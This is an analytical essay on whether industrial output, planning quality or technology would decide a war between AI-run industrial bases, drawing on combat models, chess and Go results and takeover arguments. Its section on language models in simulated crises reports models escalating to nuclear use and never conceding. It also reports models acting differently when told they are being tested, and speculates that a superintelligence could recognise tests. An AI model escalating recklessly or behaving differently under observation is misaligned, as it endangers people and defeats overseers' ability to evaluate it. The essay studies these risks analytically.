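Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, expects competition to push militaries towards such speeds over several decades. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he described swarms of thousands of drones reacting to one another while human commanders watched like coaches on the sidelines. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can pause a war that way. Leaders who wanted to stop fighting might therefore be unable to, even if the machines on both sides would obey them.

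Human hesitation has prevented disaster at least once. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. A machine could make the same inference. Scharre worries that AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. This concern is serious for present systems but weaker for a planner that reasons well about unfamiliar situations.

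Disagreement between copies of an AI might also weaken a force, though less than a fault that every copy shares. Suppose each of A's 300 machines has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to fight. If the refusals are independent, about 30 machines refuse, and the other 270 destroy B's force while losing about 19. If one flaw in the shared software causes every refusal, there is a 90 per cent chance that all 300 fight and a 10 per cent chance that none do. The average number of willing machines is the same in both cases, but with the shared flaw A loses one war in ten, however many machines it builds.

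Human armies have some protection from shared flaws because their soldiers differ. Panic can spread through an army, but it seldom reaches every unit at once. If B found a signal that triggered a flaw shared by all of A's machines, it could disable them all simultaneously. A could reduce this danger by running several different AI systems, but they might disagree more.

### Language models in simulated crises

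Researchers have put current language models in charge of imaginary states to see how they behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models escalated at first. Most of the models also took violent and nuclear actions, though rarely. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

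*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined whole crises between two nuclear powers. Three models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each level.

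| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any of them made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because of such a replacement.

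GPT-5.2's restraint depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. An opponent that had watched only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged its limits.

The rules of the game encouraged the models not to surrender, so their refusal may not mean that they lack a breakpoint. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne also told the models to play human leaders, one anxious about looking weak and the other given to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style, which is a good reason to doubt that the roles caused the differences between models. But it does not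 explain why none of them ever conceded, since both roles gave them reasons not to.

In a much larger test, models were far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Each model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent.

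Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. The actual figure was 95 per cent, so counting explains perhaps half of the difference. The rest could come from differences in the rules or the models, or from the pressure of a crisis that develops over many turns.

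Jensen and colleagues also provide evidence that copies of a model can disagree. They put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Operators could make a model more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it generates answers, but then its copies would be more likely to all make the same bad decision.

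Running the same AI would not necessarily stop A and B from fighting. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple game against copies of themselves. In each round, each player could attack or do nothing. The instructions ranked attacking a passive opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, last, being attacked while passive. War broke out in 65 per cent of games, nearly always in the first round. The figure fell to 42.5 per cent when the players could exchange messages, and rose to 100 per cent when they knew that the game would end after ten rounds.

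Models may also learn human political limits from their training. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Ratings were higher if the public supported the war and lower if many civilians would die. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. Adding one sentence that told the models this was a test of their alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, with decreases for all 20 models.

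If one sentence can make all 20 models less warlike, an enemy might find another that exploits a shared fault and makes every copy of a single model stop fighting. This is speculative, because rating a hypothetical war is very different from controlling machines in a real one.

These experiments show that an AI system can discuss strategy fluently without sharing the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and that its restraint can vary with a deadline or a single sentence. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligent systems. Current models learn from human writing about war, including Cold War strategy, and in these tests they played human leaders. A superintelligent planner might have other values, and it would presumably not change its mind because someone had reordered the options. It might also recognize a test without being told. B could then learn little about how much A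 would endure in a real war by watching A in exercises, so trying to outlast A would be risky.

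## What near-optimal planning on both sides would change

A near-optimal planner can still lose if its information is incomplete. Suppose A sees 10 of B's machines in a valley and sends 30 to destroy them. That may be the best plan given what A knows, but if B has hidden another 40 machines there, then under the square law A loses all 30 and B keeps 40 of its 50.

Time also limits planning, because a plan that takes a week to compute is useless to a machine that has one second to choose a target. Computer scientists use an approximation ratio to describe how close a quick answer comes to the best one. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), explains that a ratio of 2 guarantees a result within a factor of 2 of the optimum. If A has the resources to build 300 machines, that ratio guarantees it at least 150, still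 more than the 100 that B could build at best. With a ratio of 3, A could no longer be sure of building more than B. How close to optimal A's planning must be depends on the size of its lead.

### Less waste, equal skill and weapons never built

Better planning wastes less output. Suppose that A produces 300 units and B produces 100, but A loses 40 per cent to bad management and B loses 10 per cent. A then has 180 useful units and B has 90, a ratio of 2 to 1. Perfect management on both sides would raise it to 3 to 1. If B had wasted the larger share, better planning would have shifted the ratio in B's favour. Less waste changes the resource ratio but not m, the exponent in the contest success function that sets how strongly the ratio affects the outcome.

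In the square law, only the two sides' relative effectiveness matters, so equal gains in fighting skill do not change who wins. If better tactics double the rate at which every machine destroys enemies, the same side wins in half the time. But once factories are adding machines, a faster war can have a different winner. In the earlier case where B starts with 100 machines against A's 50, A wins if each machine can destroy half an enemy a year and loses if each can destroy one. Equal gains in fighting skill can therefore favour the side that armed first. They would not change the winner if planning sped up both sides' factories by the same factor as the fighting.

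Good planners would also foresee countermeasures. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* compares them to a chess player who leaves a rook alone because attacking it would expose the queen. In the past, new weapons often dominated until someone found a counter, as submarines did against merchant ships until convoys defeated them. A superintelligence that foresaw sonar capable of finding its missile submarines might never build them. Two such planners might build only the cheapest attacking weapons that nothing can stop and the defences they could not survive without.

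If A can build a countermeasure faster than B can build the weapon, A can wait, and neither may ever be built. If the countermeasure takes longer, A must build it in advance, even if B then never builds the weapon. Suppose A has 300 units of industrial capacity, B has 100, and each must use 60 for such defences regardless of the size of its base. A then has 240 units left and B has 40, so the ratio between them rises from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1. If the capacity needed for defences is instead proportional to the size of the base, the ratio stays at 3 to 1.

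Even near-optimal planners cannot foresee every weapon. Some weapons depend on facts that only an experiment can reveal, and a side that has run the experiment may keep the result secret.

### Perfect play and copied strategies

One argument that material decides wars between equal planners comes from board games. Some board games must end, involve no chance, and have two players who take turns and can see everything. Every finished position in such a game is a win, a loss or a draw, and earlier positions can be labelled by working backwards. The player to move wins if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, loses if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one, and can otherwise draw. Repeating this step eventually labels the opening position, so between perfect players the result is fixed before the first move.

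This reasoning would make chess trivial, an idea theorists have discussed since Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper. The economist Alexander Matros points out that chess is formally not a finite game, although most people assume it is.

Under this argument, the larger army can still lose. A chess player with an extra queen can be one move from being checkmated, and B might win if its missiles threaten all of A's factories from the start. War also breaks all of the argument's conditions, because both sides act at once, each hides what it can, and parts fail at random. Even chess, which nearly meets the conditions, has far too many positions for a computer to label one by one.

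A second argument does not depend on perfect play. In games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to influence over the future. He imagines a hostile AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans with the other 99 per cent. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much as the AI.

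A could divide itself into three groups of 100 units, each copying B's strategy. If the four equal groups have equal chances of winning, one of A's groups wins 75 per cent of the time. The contest success function gives the same figure at 3 to 1 when m is 1. A would keep its forces together if that worked better. So if the argument holds, A wins at least 75 per cent of the time, and m is at least 1 at this ratio.

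The argument holds only if A can do what B does. It fails if B has a technology that A lacks, or if B knows where A's factories are and A cannot find B's. A must also discover or work out B's strategy in time. In the salvo model, B's 100 machines can destroy all 300 of A's in the first exchange, leaving A no machines with which to copy the strategy. A near-optimal planner might think of the same strike by itself, but it would still have to be ready to launch first.

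If A wants to capture B's factories and B only wants to destroy A's, A cannot copy B's bombing without destroying the factories it wants. Taylor's argument also concerns games in which the players divide a fixed total. War destroys part of the total, so A could keep 75 per cent of the world's industry and still be worse off than before the war.

### What chess odds measure

Whether intelligence or material matters more in a conflict depends on how much extra material makes up for a given disadvantage in intelligence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* adds that this amount may vary with the level of intelligence.

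Chess provides measurements of this rate, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which its program started without a rook. The human players had an average rating of 2166, which is strong club level, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. The program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once. Every human who won played with an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program.

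The next table gives the approximate rating a human needs to break even with the program. A rating of 2400 is typical of an international master, and 2600 of a strong grandmaster. The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| The program starts without | Human's time for the game | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2600 |
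| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2400 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2900 |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2600 |

An extra rook makes up for much less skill in fast games than in slow ones. The difference is about 600 rating points, according to Leela Chess Zero, and a player with that large a rating advantage would normally score about 97 per cent. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, had an extra rook in a fast match against Leela and still lost by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Only one grandmaster, Jeffery Xiong, achieved a winning score in the queen-for-knight challenge. If battles between machines left little time to think, a better planner might overcome a larger material handicap.

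But these results depend on human mistakes. A post on Lichess, a chess website, explains that the program exploits the way humans play instead of looking for the best move against the best defence. For example, it avoids exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens its position. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that training the program for particular odds also helped greatly. These methods should fail against an opponent as good as the program, and the side with the extra piece should usually win.

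Even a small difference in material is therefore nearly decisive in chess between equal players. By the usual count, a full set of pieces and pawns, excluding the king, is worth 39 points and a rook is worth 5, so a player who gives up a rook is at a disadvantage of only 1.15 to 1. If the player with the extra rook won 99 per cent of games between equals, m would be about 33. If m were the same in war, A would be practically certain to win at 3 to 1. But chess players see the whole board, so neither can surprise the other with a hidden piece.

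### Quantity against quality in AI-enabled war

For aircraft, the trade-off is between numbers and quality. In the RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Zachary Burdette and colleagues (2026) recommend that the US military use AI to exploit mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their example of 300 autonomous fighters, which can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every fighter lost, against 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left.

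The figure of nine comes from the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which had roughly a ninefold advantage in quality over the American P-51D. The RAND team suggests that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated opponent. If so, A's threefold output could offset even the largest quality advantage B could hope for, as long as B's machines are not cheaper than A's.

Superior machines would probably cost more. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58. If B paid 4.7 units for each superior machine, its 100 units would buy 21 of them, with a combined strength of about 4,000 against A's 90,000.

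This result depends heavily on the square law, under which three cheap drones match one expensive fighter and cost 36 per cent less. Under the linear law it takes nine drones to match the fighter, and they cost nearly twice as much as it does. Battle records do not clearly support either law. Some of the saving also comes from leaving out the pilot, and neither A nor B would have pilots. A and B can both buy cheap machines, so the RAND study is more useful for choosing what to build than for predicting the winner.

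A larger force may also give little advantage until its weapons meet a minimum standard. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm attacking another. To stop the attack, defenders need about twice the attackers' effective number, which depends on both sides' weapons. If the defenders' weapons have too short a range, that effective number rises by a factor of 10 to 100, so an attack that 100 defenders could have stopped would require between 1,000 and 10,000. A near-optimal planner would choose a longer range if it knew how the attackers would manoeuvre, but the attackers have strong reason to conceal this.

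### What planners cannot know or compute

In Kriegspiel, a form of chess that Matros describes, each player sees only their own pieces. More intelligence helps a player guess where the opponent's pieces are, but it cannot reveal them. Geist applies this point to war, arguing that computers cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. By contrast, an American general quoted in Lin's review predicted in 1996 that by about 2025 it would be possible to "target anything that moves on the surface of the earth".

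A near-optimal planner may still receive false data, such as a report of troop movements planted by the enemy or a reading from a faulty sensor. To decide which reports to ignore, it needs a theory of how reports go wrong, and it cannot get that theory entirely from the same suspect reports.

Geist's other reason is computational. If A's sensors detect 30 objects, each either real or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations. With 60 objects, there are about a billion billion. Good methods can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but ScienceBlog notes that combining sensor data is "NP-hard". No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

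Lin points out that this difficulty concerns the worst cases. Typical battlefields may be much easier, and a nearly optimal answer may need far less computing than a perfect one, so hardness does not guarantee that hiding will work. But the enemy can try to create hard cases. Approximate methods also rely on assumptions about the problem, and their guarantees fail if the enemy makes those assumptions false.

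In a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which use false signals, altered images and physical decoys to mislead enemy sensors and AI. The hider has an advantage because, according to Lin, a state usually knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test countermeasures in simulations before using them.

B could offset A's larger output with decoys that take few resources to build. Suppose B uses half of its 100 units to build 50 machines and the other half to build decoys that A cannot tell from machines. If a decoy takes 1/35 of the resources of a machine, B gets 1,750 decoys, and only one in 36 of A's shots hits a real target. A's fighting strength under the square law then falls from 90,000 to 2,500, which equals B's 50², so B would win if decoys took even fewer resources.

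If A devotes the same share of its output to decoys, it regains its advantage and the fighting becomes much slower, which gives factories more time to affect the war. In the example where B starts with 100 machines and A with 50, A would win instead of losing if decoys cut each machine's kills from one a year to one every two years and used little output.

Chaos also limits planning, because small measurement errors grow rapidly in a chaotic system such as the weather. If errors double every day, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. A planner can prepare for several kinds of weather, but it cannot know a month ahead which morning will be foggy.

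Good planners would also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose A has ten equally valuable power plants and can protect nine of them, while B can attack one. If A always left the same plant unprotected, B could learn which one. A does best to choose the unprotected plant at random, and B does best to choose its target at random, so the attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If A could protect only three plants, the attack would succeed 70 per cent of the time. More resources greatly improve A's odds, but greater intelligence on either side does not remove the element of chance. Even with nine plants protected, B has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success if it can make seven independent attacks.

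### Exploitable flaws in superhuman players

Two planners can be equally good on average and still have very different weaknesses. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which programs have been far better than people for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. It led KataGo to misjudge the safety of groups of stones arranged in a ring. Human experts could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

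Attempts to repair the flaw had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One was to train KataGo on examples of the ring attack, which its developers had already done, and it learned to beat the original attacker. A new attacker, trained with 6 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, then won 91 per cent of games against it with a different trick.

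The researchers next ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for flaws and the defending program learned to resist it. A new attacker still beat the program in 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute. A program with a different kind of neural network had the same weakness.

Longer search reduced KataGo's losses to attackers but did not eliminate them. *Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker's success rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions per move. Even at that higher setting, a different attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, the newest in the study. Later versions may be harder to beat.

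Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. A and B might train their planners the same way, by having each fight simulated wars against copies of itself. A superintelligence that could reason about its own weaknesses might do better than a Go program, which cannot. But the Go results are good evidence that high average strength does not by itself remove serious flaws.

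Such a flaw would be harder to find in war. The Go attackers could play against the same program repeatedly and see how its network judged any position. B would need a copy of A's planner, or something very similar, to practise on. Stealing a copy could therefore be worth more to B than a large number of machines, and the RAND study warns that AI systems become targets for cyberattack.

### Whether the exponent should rise

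The bell-curve model of six equal factors gives a rough idea of how much equal planning might matter. If equal planning removes only the differences in skill, five sixths of the variance remains. A's chance of winning then rises from 86 to about 89 per cent, and m rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If foresight of countermeasures also removed all differences in technology, m would reach about 2.1. That assumption is optimistic, because a side can plan perfectly and still lack a discovery that its enemy has made. Deception could lower m, returning it to 1.7 if it added as much variation as equal skill removed.

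Hidden flaws would limit any increase in m. Suppose that a flaw in one side's planner decides one war in ten, and that the flaw is equally likely to be in A's planner or B's. A then cannot win more than 95 per cent of wars, however much its output counts in the rest. At 3 to 1, this keeps m below about 2.7, far below the 33 in the chess example.

Equal planning should therefore probably raise m modestly, and mainly in wars long enough for each side to observe and copy the other. In a war that one surprise attack can settle, it might not raise m at all. In the bell-curve model, increasing m from 1.7 to 1.9 helps A about as much as raising its output from 300 to 333 units. An industrial base that doubles every year would grow that much in eight weeks.

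## The argument that technology alone would decide

Two near-optimal planners can still have very different weapons. If B had discovered something that A had not, its 100 units of output might buy a force that A's 300 units could not stop. The argument that technology alone would decide a war between AI-run industrial bases has four premises:

1. A large enough technological lead outweighs any likely resource ratio.
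2. As progress speeds up, a shorter lead is enough.
3. The lead lasts until the leader can use it.
4. An attacker can choose the one kind of fighting in which its technology counts most.

Kokotajlo (2019) makes the fullest case for the first three in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo asks whether one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument matters most if B has the better technology, since a technological lead for A would only add to its advantage in output.

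### 1. A large enough lead outweighs output

Kokotajlo compares countries using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A lead of 400 points gives about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

The same scale can be used to compare technology with output. In the earlier bell-curve model, the exponent m is about 1.7, so A's output, three times B's, gives it odds of 3^1.7, or about 6.5 to 1, equivalent to about 325 points. A technological lead of 400 points gives B odds of 10 to 1. If the two advantages multiply, B has a 61 per cent chance of winning, and A would need 3.9 times B's output to make the odds even.

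Kokotajlo's examples suggest that 30 years of progress can be worth even more. He argues that by 1860 one iron-hulled steamship could have beaten a whole fleet of the best ships of 1850. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, he expects the newer side to keep winning until it runs out of ammunition. But these contests are imaginary, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian, so real battles between unequal technologies are a better test.

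At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats fought about 52,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. The Mahdists attacked across open ground, mostly with spears, swords and older rifles. About 11,000 of them died, against about 50 in the smaller army. If only the dead count as losses, each soldier in the smaller army was about 220 times as effective as each Mahdist under the linear law, and about 390 times as effective under the square law. To offset A's output, B would need a factor of only 3 under the linear law or 9 under the square law.

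Omdurman shows that technology can overwhelm numbers in a battle, but it is weaker evidence that technology can overcome greater industry. Britain also had the larger economy, and it used its industry to build a railway across the desert to supply the campaign. The Mahdist commanders also chose to attack in daylight. Two years earlier, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army had destroyed an Italian invasion force. The Ethiopians outnumbered the Italians by more than five to one, but they also had modern rifles and artillery, some of them from Italy. Ethiopia had little industry, but it had closed much of the technological gap by buying weapons.

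The 1991 Gulf War seems to be a purer case of technological superiority. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks, with about 240 combat deaths among nearly 800,000 troops. Many observers credited precision weapons, stealth aircraft, and tanks that could find targets at night and through blowing sand.

Stephen Biddle disputed this explanation in 1996. He argued that the coalition's technology worked so well because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as sheltering tanks behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them in, and failing to post troops ahead of the main position to give warning. American Marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses. When Biddle removed the Iraqi mistakes from simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply. He concluded that a more skilful Iraqi army would have inflicted far heavier losses, even against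 the same technology.

If Biddle is right, B should expect to gain less from a similar technological lead than the coalition did, because A would not make the Iraqi army's mistakes. The war also can't be used to separate the effect of technology from that of output, because the coalition's combined economy was many times larger than Iraq's.

*Situational Awareness* expects superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it did not gain control of the world. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

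American leaders held back partly because they did not want to start another world war. But their advantage was also smaller than it looks in hindsight. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to force a surrender or leave the Soviet army unable to advance into western Europe. An AI-run industrial base that doubled every year would recover from a 35 per cent loss in about seven and a half months.

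By the time the United States had enough bombs to destroy the Soviet Union, it no longer had a monopoly on them. A weapon that only B has could therefore fail to win the war if B can make only a few before A catches up.

In a passage quoted in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough mind with internet access could gain overwhelming capabilities without relying on human infrastructure, so his version of the argument does not depend on a large arsenal. He concludes that because people could not defeat a hostile superintelligence, they must prevent it from ever existing, for instance by destroying the world's AI chips. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly warns against trying to counter or keep up with superintelligent AIs.

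Both works are about AI against humans, who might not understand a weapon designed by a superintelligence, or even suspect that it was possible. A, as a superintelligence itself, could work out what B might be building, look for signs of it and try to build it first. B could still defeat A with a large enough lead, but it is harder to see how B would get one over an equally intelligent opponent.

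### 2. Faster progress shortens the lead required

Kokotajlo thinks that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. His range of 0.3 to 3 years is the equivalent lead if progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that meant five years, progress would be 20 times as fast and the required lead would be 18 months.

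The calculation works for designs, but armies also need time to build new weapons. Suppose that output stays constant and both sides spend 20 per cent of it on arms. A has 60 machines and adds 60 a year, while B starts building 20 a year of a new type that A cannot yet match. After three years, B has 60 new machines against A's 240 older ones. Under the square law, B wins if each new machine is more than 16 times as effective as an old one. After 0.3 years, B has 6 new machines against A's 78, and each must be more than 169 times as effective for B to win.

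A shorter lead is therefore enough only if production speeds up along with invention. If factories on both sides also worked 10 times as fast, 0.3 years would again be enough time to build 60 new machines against 240 old ones. But production and invention may not speed up together. Forethought points out that some kinds of technological progress might not accelerate until AI has built more physical infrastructure for running experiments.

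Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from national economies' recent doubling time of 30 years. At that rate, A's threefold output amounts to a head start of about 48 years. If technology advances with output, the larger side already has the weapons that its rival will have after that delay, so the smaller side would never have the better technology.

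However, countries can be large for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Forethought puts the American economy at eight times the size of the British one. Those three doublings would put British technology 90 years behind American technology, but the difference in output comes mostly from population. An AI-run base could likewise be larger because it has more land, ore or factories. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double every year assumes no new technology, so A could become twice as large as B by building more copies of machines that B also has. The claim is more plausible when the larger economy got ahead by using better technology, as an economy that automated first would have done.

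### 3. The lead lasts

In Kokotajlo's original model, research projects either publish their discoveries or keep them secret. Every project can use published discoveries, but only the discoverer can use a secret one. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to build on, so it discovers new ones faster and can pull further ahead even if its rivals together discover more than it does.

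Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think a project could keep its secrets for long enough. AI companies already operate for years without making a profit, so they need not sell everything they invent. Spying may also remain slow, because people would still do it. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but needed four more years to make its own. That delay was partly industrial, though, because even with stolen documents, Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build reactors.

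Kokotajlo later retracted this part of his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. To explain the difference, he described two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches each point three seconds after the first. He compared discoveries that everyone can use to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind supplies most of the acceleration, the leader gains only a little distance, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

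Suppose that technology advances by 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, a lead of three years. If shared discoveries raise the pace to 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. A three-year lead at the new pace would take 900 ideas, as many as a 30-year lead at the old pace, but shared discoveries do not add to the 90 that only the leader has.

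Kokotajlo still thought that one AI company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the important research. His correction also applies less to enemies than to companies that publish and trade. If A and B share no research, a three-year lead remains three years and, at 300 ideas a year, would contain the full 900 ideas. Whether B could keep its lead would then depend mainly on how quickly A could copy B's work.

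Kokotajlo argued that when research sped up, leaks and espionage would hardly speed up with it. If AIs did all the secret work in a data centre, spies would have no people to recruit, and a less advanced rival would struggle to break into the computers. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with clues such as a captured machine or a public demonstration.

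They had been imagining different opponents. Kokotajlo was thinking of a country with superintelligence facing one without it, or one whose AI was months behind. He agreed that if both sides had superintelligent workers and invention became 100 times faster, copying might become almost 100 times faster too. A and B are in that position because both are assumed to be near-optimal planners.

Suppose human engineers would need three years to copy one of B's machines, and B's research is 100 times as fast as human research. If A's AI also works 100 times as fast as people, it can copy the machine in 11 days, and in that time B makes only as much progress as people would in three years. But if A's AI is only 10 times as fast as people, copying takes 110 days. B then makes 30 years' worth of human progress, and the design may be useless by the time A can produce its copy.

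Davidson accepted that a six-month delay could matter enormously while AI software was improving rapidly. He estimated that the leader might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. But he expected software progress to slow eventually, which would allow the follower's AI to catch up. If industry still had years of growth ahead, the follower might then have time to copy the leader's physical technology too. Kokotajlo expected software and industry to advance together, so the leader would already control most of the useful machinery.

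Davidson's point is stronger for A and B because neither starts with inferior AI. But A cannot copy a weapon it has never seen, so the speed of copying makes no difference if B keeps one hidden until an attack that destroys A's factories.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, models the economic side of this question using a leader and a follower whose differences in technology, use of AI, and hardware affect one another. In about 21 per cent of 4,000 simulations, the two converged. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28 per cent, the gap was set to widen, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

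These percentages depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. One setting determines whether a technological gap tends to widen or close by itself, and Sytsma drew its value at random from −0.30 to 0.50. Gaps tend to widen when the value is positive, which it was by design in about five out of eight simulations. Of the simulations that reached a 100-fold difference, 96 per cent had a positive value. The effect of the head start is more informative. Extending it from 3 months to 24 barely changed how often the two sides converged, but it raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent when investment could adjust quickly.

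Present leads in AI are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The lag is longer for some militarily useful skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

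These lags fall near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. But in his argument, a lead of 0.3 years is enough only if progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution and the leader keeps its lead at that pace. The comparison also covers only released models, and companies' unreleased models may be further ahead. A country that leads in AI also still has to design, test and build weapons before it leads in weapons.

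### 4. The attacker chooses where to fight

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* predicts that B would attack wherever its technology counts most. That prediction depends on there being at least one kind of fighting in which B's technology gives it a decisive advantage. Suppose there are 20 kinds of fighting, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving B that advantage. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent.

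B must also turn a victory there into victory in the whole war. If it can do so a quarter of the time, its chance of having at least one winning option falls to 22 per cent. Each new generation of weapons gives B another opportunity, because it can change which kinds of fighting favour attack. Over three independent generations, the chance rises to 53 per cent. But the same changes may also give A a way to attack that B cannot defend against.

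Russia's war against Ukraine is a difficult case for the premise. Russia could attack with ground troops, missiles, aircraft, warships and hackers, and it tried them all without winning a quick victory. Ukraine had more success in choosing a favourable kind of fighting at sea, though this success did not spread to the land war. With hardly any navy, Ukraine used missiles and drone boats to drive Russian warships from the western Black Sea, and it resumed shipping grain from its ports.

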